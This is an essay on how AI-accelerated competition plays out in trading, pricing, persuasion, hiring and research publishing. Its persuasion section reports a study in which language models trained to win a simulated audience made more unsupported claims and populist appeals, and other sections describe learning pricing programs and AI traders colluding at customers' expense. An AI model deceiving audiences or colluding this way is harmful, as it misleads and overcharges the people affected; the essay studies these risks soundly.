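Speeding up a contest discourages cheating only if rivals also respond to it sooner. If AI lets two firms make ten times as many moves in a year, but they still need a year to notice cheating, the cheat profits for just as long.

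In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) tested how quick replies affect cooperation. Students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, played the prisoner's dilemma in anonymous pairs, changing partners after each 60-second game. Some could switch between cooperating and defecting at any time, and they saw their partner's current choice on the screen while their earnings added up continuously. Others played the same minute in eight stages and saw their partner's choice only at the end of each stage. A third group made a single choice for the whole minute. Once the students had some practice, the median rate of mutual cooperation was 89% in continuous play, 25% with eight stages and zero with a single choice.

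According to the standard theory of repeated games, none of the students should have cooperated, because they all knew when the game would end. A selfish player would defect at the last moment, so the partner should defect just before that, and so on back to the beginning. The students in continuous play did defect, but mostly in the last few seconds. Before that, a typical partner responded to a defection in about 0.6 seconds, so the defector gained less than a cent.

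Friedman and Oprea explained these results by assuming that players don't mind missing a very small gain. On a scale where mutual cooperation pays 10 and cooperating with a defector pays 0, their formula for the share of time that the median pair cooperates is

1 − √2 · xτ/(10 − y),

where x is the reward for defecting alone, y is the payoff when both defect, and τ is the time needed to reply, as a fraction of the whole game. For x = 18, y = 4 and eight stages (τ = 1/8), the formula gives 47%, and the students managed 50%. Friedman and Oprea then varied the number of stages from 2 to 60. Cooperation never got going with two or four stages, and rose almost in a straight line as the delay shrank. The formula did less well with the easiest payoffs, where it predicted 59% cooperation and the students reached 75%.

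I think this is the best evidence that speed can help, because only the timing differed between the groups. But the students had unusually good conditions. Each faced one opponent, could see exactly what that opponent was doing, and played for about $17.50 in all. A company with twenty competitors can't easily punish one of them without hurting the rest.

Outsiders may also be worse off when rivals escape their dilemma by cooperating. Friedman and Oprea give the example of ATPCO, a computerised system from the early 1990s that let airlines adjust their fares quickly and watch one another's. The US Department of Justice concluded that the airlines were using it to keep prices high, which cost consumers up to $2 billion.

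### When the evidence is noisy

Outside the laboratory, rivals often can't tell who has cheated. A firm's sales may fall because a competitor secretly cut its prices, or because customers bought less that month. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, separated the effects of a lower interest rate, which makes the future count for more, a shorter time between moves, and a shorter delay before information arrives. If everyone can see what everyone else does, all three help cooperation in the same way. If the information is noisy, a lower interest rate still helps, but faster moves and faster reports can destroy cooperation.

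A short period provides very little evidence of whether a rival is cheating. Suppose two states have promised not to hack each other. Criminals still cause about ten incidents a year in each state, at random times, and a state whose rival cheats suffers about 20 in total. If a state counts incidents once a year and retaliates when there are more than 15, it has about a 5% chance of punishing an innocent rival and an 84% chance of catching a cheat.

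Now suppose the state counts incidents every month and retaliates after three or more. Each count again has about a 5% chance of triggering retaliation against an innocent rival, but with twelve counts a year, that rival has nearly an even chance of suffering at least one wrongful retaliation. Each count also catches a cheat only 23% of the time. A stricter threshold would mean fewer wrongful retaliations but more undetected cheating.

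If the states collected the data every day but agreed to act on it only once a year, a state that knew in October that the count was low could cheat until December with little risk. Slow reports remove this temptation, because nobody knows during the year how much cheating would go unpunished.

*Frequency of interaction, communication and collusion* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, 2019) tested how speed affects collusion in a laboratory market with two firms. Theory predicts that quicker reactions will help firms collude up to a point, because cheating becomes less profitable, and hinder them beyond it, because firms start to punish each other over too few unclear signals. The results depended heavily on whether the players could talk to each other first. When they could, they colluded more often at an intermediate speed than at a low or high one. Collusion harms customers, but the same logic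 applies to rivals whose restraint everyone would welcome.

AI might give the two states better evidence as well as more speed. If it could trace attacks reliably, they could respond quickly without making so many mistakes. If it only shortened the time between an alarm and a retaliation, they would probably be better off without it. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a similar difficulty among AI developers. In the model, firms would stop a dangerous race if their rivals stopped, but when they can't observe one another well, they hold out to see who gives up first.

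### A lead that nobody can answer

We have assumed so far that a rival who falls behind can still retaliate. But some contests might end with one successful move, such as a first strike that destroys the other side's weapons or a product that takes the whole market before anyone can copy it. Threats of later punishment then deter much less.

Suppose that escalating gives the cheat a probability q of a permanent lead and 5 points in every later round. If the attempt fails, both sides escalate and get 1 point per round as before. Holding back is now worthwhile only if q is no greater than

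1 − 1/(2δ).

With a discount factor of 0.9, cheating is worthwhile once the chance of gaining a permanent lead exceeds about 44%. Quicker replies to an ordinary escalation push the discount factor towards 1, which raises this threshold, but never above 50%. Beyond 50%, a selfish rival will try for a permanent lead however patient it is. Fear makes this worse, because a side that expects the other to try has a reason to try first.

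Faster moves can make a contest more harmful even when rivals take as long as before to respond. Suppose a cheat gains one unit of advantage a month, the others need six months to notice, and a lead of ten units is decisive. The cheat is six units ahead when the others find out, so they can still catch up. If AI doubles the cheat's pace, the lead is twelve units by then, and it is too late. AI companies may be slow to notice each other's gains because they often keep their newest systems private. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of competing AI firms, therefore assumes that a firm's internal capabilities become visible only after a lag.

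It is unclear how often one side can gain a decisive lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that argues against a race to build highly capable AI, points out that rivals can steal a leader's technology or sabotage its work. The threat alone might discourage anyone from rushing ahead. This argument depends on whether AI makes theft easier or harder, and on how far governments would go. But even a lead that isn't decisive can be dangerous if one side believes it could be.

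### Conditions for harm

Speeding up a contest is likely to do more harm if any of these is true:

- The rivals' reactions speed up more than the costs and rules that restrain them, and each side reacts to the other's strength and not just to the gap between them.
- Moves become cheaper, the rivals respond by making more of them, and each move hurts outsiders.
- The rivals retaliate sooner on evidence that is no better than before.
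- One side could gain a decisive lead before the others notice.

Speeding up a contest helps if it lets rivals reliably detect cheating sooner, as long as the public benefits from their restraint. It also helps if corrective processes speed up more than the rivals' moves, or if the contest produces something people want, such as new medicines. It changes little if everything speeds up together and the contest was going to settle anyway, or if rivals make more moves but take just as long to catch a cheat and nobody can get decisively ahead.

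Several of these conditions can hold in the same contest. A hospital and an insurer deal with each other every day and can see each other's letters, so in principle AI could help them agree to argue less, as the Cleveland Clinic's pilot with Optum Rx suggests. But extra letters now cost almost nothing, and an insurer deals with hundreds of hospitals, so an agreement with one doesn't stop the others from sending more.

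## What happened when financial trading was sped up?

Financial trading is the best-measured contest over speed, because exchanges can record orders to within a millionth of a second. In high-frequency trading, firms use computers to buy and sell in thousandths or millionths of a second, usually for a tiny profit on each trade. Most of this history predates modern AI. The trades that depend most on speed need only a simple rule, and they happen too fast for a language model to read anything. High-frequency trading is therefore better evidence of what happens when a contest speeds up than of what AI in particular will do.

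As recently as the 1990s, people on trading floors and at desks handled most trades. By 2010, a company called Spread Networks had spent $300 million on a cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13 (a blink takes about 400). Some trading firms reportedly paid $300,000 a month to use the cable (Romero, 2015, *The Need for (Trading) Speed*), but within a few years microwave towers had made it obsolete.

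### How the first trader profits

Two popular investments follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One is a futures contract called the E-mini, which trades in Chicago. The other is a fund called SPY, whose shares trade in New York. Their prices should move together, so a jump in Chicago tells everyone what is about to happen in New York. With made-up prices, a race goes like this:

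1. A market maker, a firm that stands ready to trade with anyone, offers to buy SPY at $100.00 and sell it at $100.02. The gap between the two prices, called the spread, is how it earns its living.
2. The E-mini jumps in Chicago. SPY was worth $100.01 and is now worth $100.11.
3. The market maker sends the exchange a message to cancel its old offer. At the same moment, other firms send messages to buy at $100.02.
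4. The exchange deals with messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a rival's message arrives first, the rival makes 9 cents and the market maker loses 9 cents.

Traders call this "sniping" or "latency arbitrage." If a market maker races nine equally fast firms, it loses nine times out of ten, even though all ten saw the news at the same instant.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of the exchanges for this and argue that ordinary investors end up paying for it. A market maker has to set a spread wide enough to cover what it loses to snipers. If every price jump has the same size J, their condition for the spread s simplifies to

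(investors' trades per minute) × s/2 = (jumps per minute) × (J − s/2).

Suppose investors make nine trades a minute and the price jumps by 10 cents once a minute. Half the spread is then 1 cent, because 9 × 1 = 1 × (10 − 1), and investors pay 9 cents a minute. The market maker loses an average of 8.1 cents of this to nine snipers and keeps 0.9 cents, which is also what each sniper makes. As long as racing is profitable, more firms will join or buy better equipment, until they spend the whole 9 cents on cables, towers and engineers. Investors pay the same 9 cents whether the racers take a second or a microsecond to react.

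Trading data from 2005 to 2011 fit this account well. The prices of the E-mini and SPY moved almost perfectly together over a minute or an hour, but hardly at all together over a millisecond. The median opportunity to profit from the difference lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, while the profit per opportunity stayed about the same. Budish and his co-authors estimated that these opportunities were worth about $75 million a year for this one pair of investments.

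The competition for trading speed is an unusually clear example of an arms race. But because the profit available on each opportunity stayed constant, investors lost about as much per opportunity to the slower traders of 2005 as to the faster ones of 2011. This evidence suggests that the race was wasteful at either speed, and that going faster didn't add much to the cost.

### What the races cost, and what automation saved

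For years nobody could say how common these races were, because ordinary market data don't show the traders who tried to snipe an offer and arrived too late. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in autumn 2015, including the failed ones. One of the three worked for the UK's financial regulator, which has the legal power to demand such records.

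The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most often the winner beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the runner-up's and was processed first only because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. Races made up about a fifth of all trading in these shares, and six firms won 82% of them.

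The average race was worth only about £2, but each share had 537 races a day, which comes to roughly £1,100 a day per share. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the total at about $5 billion a year for the world's stock markets. They extrapolated this figure from one exchange in one autumn, so it could be well off. It also leaves out futures, bonds and currencies, where similar races take place.

The cost to an individual investor is about 0.005% of the value of a trade, or 50p on £10,000. That is easy to ignore, so hardly anyone has much reason to oppose the present system. The handful of firms that win most of the races have good reason to defend it, because they have far more at stake.

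Still, computers have made trading much cheaper, and Aquilina and colleagues agree that the change from human to electronic trading brought clear improvements overall. But most of the fall in costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds, so investors probably gained much less from the racing than from the original switch to computers. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would cut investors' trading costs by another 17%.

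Defenders of high-frequency trading could reply that firms might not have automated so much without the hope of winning races. They may be partly right, but most of the savings came before the later race, so it is still hard to credit the race with them.

### The Flash Crash

This steady cost is a nuisance, but fast markets can also fail suddenly. In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell by 5 or 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated the crash together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes a long summary of their findings.

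Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The company set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought some of the first contracts, but these firms rarely hold much for long and soon started selling. Their trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

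Real buyers were running out by then. In 14 seconds, the fast traders passed more than 27,000 contracts among themselves, about half of all the trading, and ended up holding only about 200 more. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato. At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price of the E-mini stabilised and began to rise.

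Trading in individual shares then broke down. Many firms' programs had shut themselves off when prices moved too far, and with so few buyers and sellers left, some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level. A sale at half price fell short of that cutoff, so a small investor who had sold at that price was not compensated.

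The fund had made a sale of this size before. That time it placed some orders by hand and used programs that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours, compared with twenty minutes on 6 May. The market was already under stress on the day of the crash, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is some of the best evidence that speed alone can do harm.

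Investigators have disagreed somewhat over how much to blame the high-frequency traders. In the speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010), Berman, an SEC official who worked on the inquiry, said the fast traders hadn't directly caused the wave of selling, but they "did ride that wave down" and took about as many offers from the market as they supplied. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011) similarly concluded that these traders didn't trigger the crash but made it worse. Euromoney's *Hot potato may be a red herring* reported that some people in the industry doubted that the fund's sale was the cause.

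In the final version of the 2011 paper, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared the crash with the three days before it. While prices were falling, the fast traders behaved much as they had on the earlier days. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they couldn't have absorbed a sale of 75,000. They also did a lot of what looks like sniping. On the earlier days, they made 34% of the purchases in which a buyer accepts a price already on offer, but 58% of those that came just before the price rose.

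Ordinary market makers changed how they traded during the Flash Crash, and fewer of them were active during parts of it. But the fast traders behaved much as they did every day, and the fund's program did what its users had told it to do. The crash therefore fits the definition of a structural risk better than most of the usual examples.

Bad information made the crash worse. Many of the firms that had stopped trading told Berman's colleagues that prices were moving so fast they couldn't tell a real fall from an error in their data. Shares in Procter & Gamble, which makes soap and nappies, were down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later. Almost nobody was confident enough to buy them at what turned out to be a huge discount.

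The responses came at very different speeds. The five-second pause worked because somebody had programmed it in advance. Within five weeks the SEC had approved "circuit breakers", which stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves 10% within five minutes. The explanation took until the end of September, partly because Berman's team needed three months to assemble the share-trading records. Rules can evidently keep up with machines if people write them beforehand and machines apply them, but people still have to guess correctly where the next problem will be. In October 2014 the market for US government bonds had its own flash event.

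### Making speed worth less

Circuit breakers limit the damage from a crash, but they don't stop the race for speed. Budish and colleagues propose removing the reason to race through frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price.

Being faster would then matter only for news that arrived at the very end of the interval. If one firm is 0.1 milliseconds faster than another and auctions take place every 100 milliseconds, the faster firm has an advantage on about one piece of news in a thousand. Even then, it would have to outbid the other fast firms that had seen the same news, which would push the price up to roughly its new value and leave little profit.

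A speed bump is a smaller change. The exchange delays some orders by a fraction of a second so that traders can update their old offers before anyone snipes them. The delay can't be the same for every message, because then it wouldn't change who came first.

Only some exchanges have adopted these ideas. Aquilina and colleagues list five proposals for speed bumps between 2015 and 2019. In 2016 the SEC approved one of them, a plan by the American exchange IEX to delay orders by 350 millionths of a second. In 2020 it rejected another, from Cboe EDGA, that would have delayed only traders who accept other people's offers. Cboe's European exchange has held very short auctions since 2015, but alongside continuous trading. In March 2020, Taiwan's stock exchange replaced batch auctions with continuous trading.

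Budish (2023), in *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*, a talk to other economists, points to exchanges' income as the reason more of them don't use batch auctions. US exchanges charge only about a hundredth of a cent per share on each side of a trade, but they make more than $1 billion a year from selling fast connections and data. In a model by Budish and two co-authors, the first exchange to switch to batch auctions would win customers and make money, but its competitors would then copy it and nobody could charge for speed any more. The exchanges may therefore all do better by not switching, like players cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but at investors' expense. Budish thinks a regulator might only need to persuade one exchange to go first.

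### What AI might add

Regulators' recent warnings about AI in trading focus more on many programs doing the same thing at once than on speed. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the British financial system, raised this danger in April 2025. In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, warned that AI trading agents could amplify price swings if they reacted in unison, and that they might need new rules (Constantin, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). The committee returned to the subject in November and looked at what might happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

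Relying on the same AI model could make trading firms more likely to leave the market together. Suppose each of a hundred firms has a 5% chance of pulling out on a bad day. If they decide independently, about five will leave, and there is practically no chance of losing half of them. If they all rely on the same model, there could be a 5% chance of losing every one. The 2010 Flash Crash became so severe partly because many firms withdrew together, even though they were using their own programs.

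AI traders might also learn to cooperate at other people's expense. Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the same committee, raised the possibility of collusion. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research in which AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. In a milder case, market makers could learn not to undercut each other, and investors would pay wider spreads.

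All of this could happen, but it may not happen soon. In *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), human traders say that the risk of an agent going rogue and the value of personal relationships will keep them in work for a while. They have an obvious interest in thinking so, but their employers also want to avoid losing a fortune to an untested program. Some official concerns about AI aren't about trading agents. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) lists high share prices, small investors' borrowing and weak cybersecurity among the worries of three regulatory bodies.

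*Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reports that supervisors have also begun to use AI to monitor firms' exposures and communications. This could speed up data gathering, which took Berman's team months. It wouldn't help much during a crash that lasts a few minutes, unless supervisors also let their software stop the trading.

### How far the lessons travel

The clearest lesson for other contests is that the rules determine how much being faster helps. Trading firms spent fortunes to save microseconds because exchanges process orders in the order they arrive. A batch auction would make most of that spending pointless without slowing anyone's computer. Rules may also reward being first in other rivalries that AI speeds up. For example, if a university accepts the first hundred qualified applicants, they will race to apply. A lottery among everyone who applies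 by Friday would remove the reason to rush.

Finance also suggests that a contest can become many times faster without becoming much more expensive, as long as the prize stays the same size. The danger came more from programs reacting to one another before anyone could check whether the prices made sense. Other automated contests could have the same problem, particularly if a false alarm can set off a real response.

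But stock markets have some protections that most contests lack. An exchange can see every order, halt all trading at once and cancel some trades afterwards. Nobody can do this for two armies or for a hospital and its insurers. Trading losses are also mostly financial, and in the flash crash of 6 May 2010 most prices were back to normal within about half an hour. A similar failure in a contest with weapons might do damage that nobody could undo.

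## What happens when sellers, advertisers, job applicants and researchers all use AI?

AI has also made it quicker or cheaper to compete for money or attention in the many fields where microseconds don't matter. Online shops can respond to a rival's price within the hour, advertisers can test many versions of a message, and job applicants and researchers can produce polished text in seconds. The evidence is mixed on whether they are all now doing more work for the same rewards, as they would be if AI simply sped up arms races. Among sellers, faster responses to rivals' prices seem to have weakened competition.

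### Prices

In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) studied how some large online retailers set their prices. The most advanced could change a price within an hour, and their software appeared to respond automatically to rivals. They also charged the least. For the same products, a retailer that changed its prices daily charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and those that changed them weekly charged about 30% more. Retailers charged these different prices even though online customers can compare dozens of shops with a few clicks, which many people expected to keep prices low.

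Software that automatically undercuts a competitor can raise prices for everyone, even though it looks like fierce competition. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* gives the example of two shops that would normally both charge $15. If one installs a program that always sets its price $3 below the other's, the other shop raises its price to $20, and the shop with the program charges $17.

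Some invented sales figures show why the slower shop would do this. Suppose each item costs the shops $10, and each shop sells

45 − 6*p* + 5*r*

items a day, where *p* is its own price and *r* is its rival's. When both charge $15, each sells 30 items and makes $150. Once the program is running, a slower shop that stays at $15 faces a rival at $12, sells 15 items and makes only $75.

If the faster shop's price stayed at $12, the slower shop could make about $84 by cutting its own price to $13.75. But the faster shop's program would immediately cut its price to $10.75, and the slower shop would make about $61. The slower shop makes more by raising its price, because the program then raises the faster shop's price too. At $20, the slower shop makes $100, the most it can, and the faster shop makes $301. Every customer pays at least $2 more than before.

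The shops haven't agreed on anything, so this isn't collusion in the usual sense. The slower shop makes less than it did at the start, which gives it a reason to buy faster software. That part resembles an arms race. But even if every shop had fast software, simple pricing rules could still keep prices as high as a cartel would, according to Brookings.

Software can also learn to keep prices high without anyone giving it a rule. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pairs of simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program could choose from 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round. For each of the 225 pairs of past prices and each of the 15 possible next prices, it kept an estimate, Q, of the profit it could expect from then on. After every round it updated one estimate:

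new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit this round + δ × best Q available next round)

Here α controls how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ is again the discount factor. The programs chose prices at random at first and experimented less over time. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

The pricing programs ended up with 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make. If competition gave each firm $100 and a cartel gave each $200, the programs would make $170 to $190 each. They had learned to punish a price cut by lowering their own prices for a while and then gradually raising them. Programs with no memory couldn't punish price cuts, and their prices stayed close to competitive levels. With three or four firms, the programs colluded less, but still substantially.

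Calvano and colleagues showed that programs can learn to collude, but not that the programs firms actually use do so. The main weakness of their experiment is how long the learning took. In one typical set-up the programs needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take 97 years at one price change an hour. Prices began to rise much earlier, and a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it. But Brookings also mentions research in which the collusion disappeared once the programs were given the information that lower prices attract more customers.

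German petrol stations provide better evidence about real markets. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017, and Harrington (2024) names one supplier, a2i Systems, whose product many stations adopted. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of the stations that used such software, so they looked for stations whose pricing had changed abruptly. Most of the changes came at about the time the software arrived. Because stations that choose to buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, the researchers used decisions at the brands' headquarters to predict which stations would adopt it.

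Margins, the difference between what a station charges and what it pays, rose only at stations that had competitors. Where there were two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand, a station with no competitors should have gained from it too.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In a 2020 draft, Assad and the others made an early estimate that the rise was 9% for stations with competitors and 28% where both stations in a pair had adopted the software. Clark and Ershov, two of the co-authors, write only that the software "may have softened competition". It is also unclear whether the programs learned to avoid price wars or followed rules that had the same effect.

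In this contest, AI made it easier for sellers to watch rivals and respond to them. Sellers gained at their customers' expense. Quick responses made rivals less aggressive, as in Friedman and Oprea's experiment, so anyone looking only for frantic price cutting would miss the harm.

### Persuasion

Advertisers and politicians can use AI to write more messages and train it on whatever their audiences respond to. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested how this training affects honesty. "Moloch" is Scott Alexander's name for multipolar traps.

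They used small versions of two freely available language models, Qwen and Llama, and gave them three kinds of work. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. The training went like this:

1. The model writes two messages about the same product, candidate or story.
2. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, plays 20 people with different life stories. Each of them comments on the two messages and picks one.
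3. The researchers train the model to write more like the message that most of the audience preferred. In one version of the training, the model also learns to predict the audience's comments.

Afterwards, the trained model competed against its untrained self on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories. A larger AI model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for claims that the original material didn't support. These are the results for the version that used the audience's comments:

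| Setting | Model | Contests won after training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. In a post about a bombing, a model changed the death toll from "at least 78" to 80. Campaign statements also became more populist, for example by accusing opponents of attacking the Constitution.

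The figures people usually quote from this study sound worse. El and Zou's summary reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, where the share of Qwen's posts containing it rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. It also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs. In the run where sales rose 6.3%, deception rose 5.7%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41%.

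It is also unclear how much the deception helped the models win. Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate at the same time. El and Zou showed some of the sales pitches to people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. The training therefore made the pitches more persuasive to humans. But the pitches may have improved in several ways, so the test doesn't show that people liked the false claims.

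A simulated audience is probably easier to fool than a real one, because it can't look up a fact, return a disappointing product or warn its friends. The results also changed when El and Zou described the audience by age, education and income instead of by life story. Misleading sales pitches still increased by 18% on average, and populism by 19%. Disinformation in the election statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

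The experiment also stops before an arms race could begin. Each model had one round of training and then competed against an untrained opponent. If two rival sellers both trained their models this way, each would presumably go back to winning about half the time, and the additional false claims would remain. That would fit Alexander's description of a trap very well. But no model in this study was trained in response to a rival's training, so we don't know from it whether deception would keep rising over later rounds or level off.

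The law and at least one AI company already set some limits. American law forbids deceptive sales practices, so a company whose AI falsely advertises a silicone case could face penalties. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election material, the company's system rejected the job, but they found no similar restriction on sales or social media. El and Zou have good evidence that rewarding a model for popularity can make it less honest, but they didn't measure whether real advertising has become more deceptive.

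### Job applications

Employers used to be able to learn something about an applicant's skill from a good cover letter, even if they didn't much care about the writing. Suppose a tailored letter takes a skilled applicant 20 minutes and an unskilled one an hour, because the unskilled applicant first has to work out what the job involves. If a better chance of getting the job is worth 40 minutes of anyone's time, only the skilled applicant will write the letter. Economists call such a letter a signal, following Michael Spence's work in 1973. If AI cuts the time to a minute for both applicants, they will both send a tailored letter, and the employer won't be able to tell them apart from their letters.

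In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) found that something like this happened on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. They looked at coding jobs, for which applicants send a written proposal and a price. The website recorded how long each applicant spent on a proposal, and the researchers used a language model to score how closely the proposal matched the job.

Before language models became common, employers were willing to pay more to hire applicants who wrote tailored proposals. Scoring one standard deviation higher on tailoring (a typical amount of variation) improved an applicant's chances as much as lowering their bid by $26, when most bids were between $30 and $250. This made sense because applicants who tailored their proposals had put in more effort and were more likely to finish the job successfully.

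In April 2023 the website introduced a tool that writes proposals with AI. Among proposals written with the tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort. After language models came into wide use, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and a tailored proposal no longer predicted that the applicant would do the job well. These measurements from a real market are strong evidence that proposals lost most of their value as a signal.

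Galdin and Silbert simulated the same market without written proposals to estimate who gains and who loses. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Workers as a group were about 4% worse off, even after counting the time they saved on writing, while employers were very slightly better off because they paid less.

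Able workers lost out for two reasons. Employers could learn very little about ability from the other information on the site, such as ratings. And more able workers tended to need higher pay, so they were at a disadvantage once applicants could compete only on price.

The simulation probably shows something close to the worst case, because it assumes proposals become completely useless and employers find nothing to replace them. A real employer could set a short paid test or hold an interview. These take more work than reading a letter, so some of the time applicants save would become extra work for employers.

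Employers could also use AI to screen the applications. This might restore some of the lost information if the software can check applicants' claims against their past work. If it only scores the text, applicants can use AI to write whatever scores well, and the two sides could end up like the hospitals and insurers that now argue through software. Galdin and Silbert's results cover only the applicants' side, so they don't show which outcome is more likely.

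So far, hiring is only partly an arms race. Applicants have to use AI because everyone else does, and it gives them little advantage, but each application takes less effort than before. The harm is that employers learn less from cover letters, which mainly hurts the people who used to write the best ones. Hiring could still become a full arms race if applicants used the time they saved to apply for many more jobs, since employers would then have to read or filter all of those applications.

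### Research papers

The number of scientific papers has grown. Many researchers post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive, before a journal reviews them. Volunteer moderators check that each paper is on topic and meets basic scholarly standards, but they don't check whether its results are correct.

arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Submissions therefore grew by about 10% a year over the first eight years and by about 40% a year over the next two. AI is the most obvious cause of the faster growth, but some of the growth may have other causes. Submissions in arXiv's own AI category rose more than sixfold in those two years, and some of that increase must come from more people studying AI.

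Boboris writes that before AI there was "an easily discernible, practical limit" on how many papers one person could produce. This is another of the physical limits that Alexander thought kept competition bearable. Researchers compete for jobs and grants partly on the length of their publication lists, so each has a reason to write more when writing takes less effort, as in Tullock's contest. If everyone publishes twice as much, nobody's list stands out more than before, but the moderators have twice as much to read.

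A small increase in papers can cause long delays if the moderators are already busy. Suppose they can check 1,300 papers a day. Nobody waits if 1,250 arrive, but if 1,350 arrive, the backlog grows by 50 a day, and after two months a new paper waits more than two days. The September submissions also led to almost 9,000 requests for help from arXiv's staff and moderators.

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, is quoted in 404 Media (Gault, 2026) as saying that a fairly small share of authors submit many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time. As a result, good papers can wait for days or weeks. arXiv has also seen more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more studies split into several papers.

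arXiv has tightened its rules several times. In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and opinion papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. In January 2026 it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one. Authors now risk a year's suspension if they submit text that an AI has clearly written and nobody has checked. CERN Courier (2026) lists some of the giveaways, such as references to papers that don't exist and notes from the AI telling the author to fill in the real numbers.

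On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, counting any that the moderators reject. It called the limit a stopgap while it improved its procedures. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

This was about 4% more than in September, compared with the rise of about 3% expected from the recent trend. One month is too short to judge the policy, and the number might have been higher without it. But there are good reasons to expect a small effect. Few people write more than two papers a month, so the limit can't do much about a large number of authors who each write slightly more. It also applies only to the person who submits the paper, so the members of a large research group can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out.

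The limit may also keep out good work. Avasthi (2026) argues that AI lets a scientist get from a question to a result in days instead of months, so arXiv now ties the pace of science to how much time its volunteers have. (Avasthi had an AI model organise the post from a list of complaints and then revised it.) The objection is reasonable, because forty thousand papers a month could include twice as much useful research as twenty thousand, and readers would then be better off even if they had to wait longer for it.

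Error rates might help settle this question, since the number of papers can't. ChatAI, a news site, reports that a study in *The Lancet* of 2.5 million biomedical papers found invented references in about one in 2,828 papers in 2023 and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. If the report is accurate, invented references became about ten times as common, although more than 99% of papers still had none. Most arXiv papers are in other fields, so this is only indirect evidence about arXiv submissions.

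### More activity or more harm?

Publishing best fits the definition of an arms race. Researchers have a reason to keep up with one another, output has risen far above its old trend, and the extra work falls on volunteers and readers. But nobody has shown that researchers write more because their rivals do, and many may just be using a helpful tool. The persuasion experiment shows how a similar race could start, but it had only one round. In hiring, there is pressure to keep up, but effort isn't growing. Pricing software can make rivals compete less aggressively.

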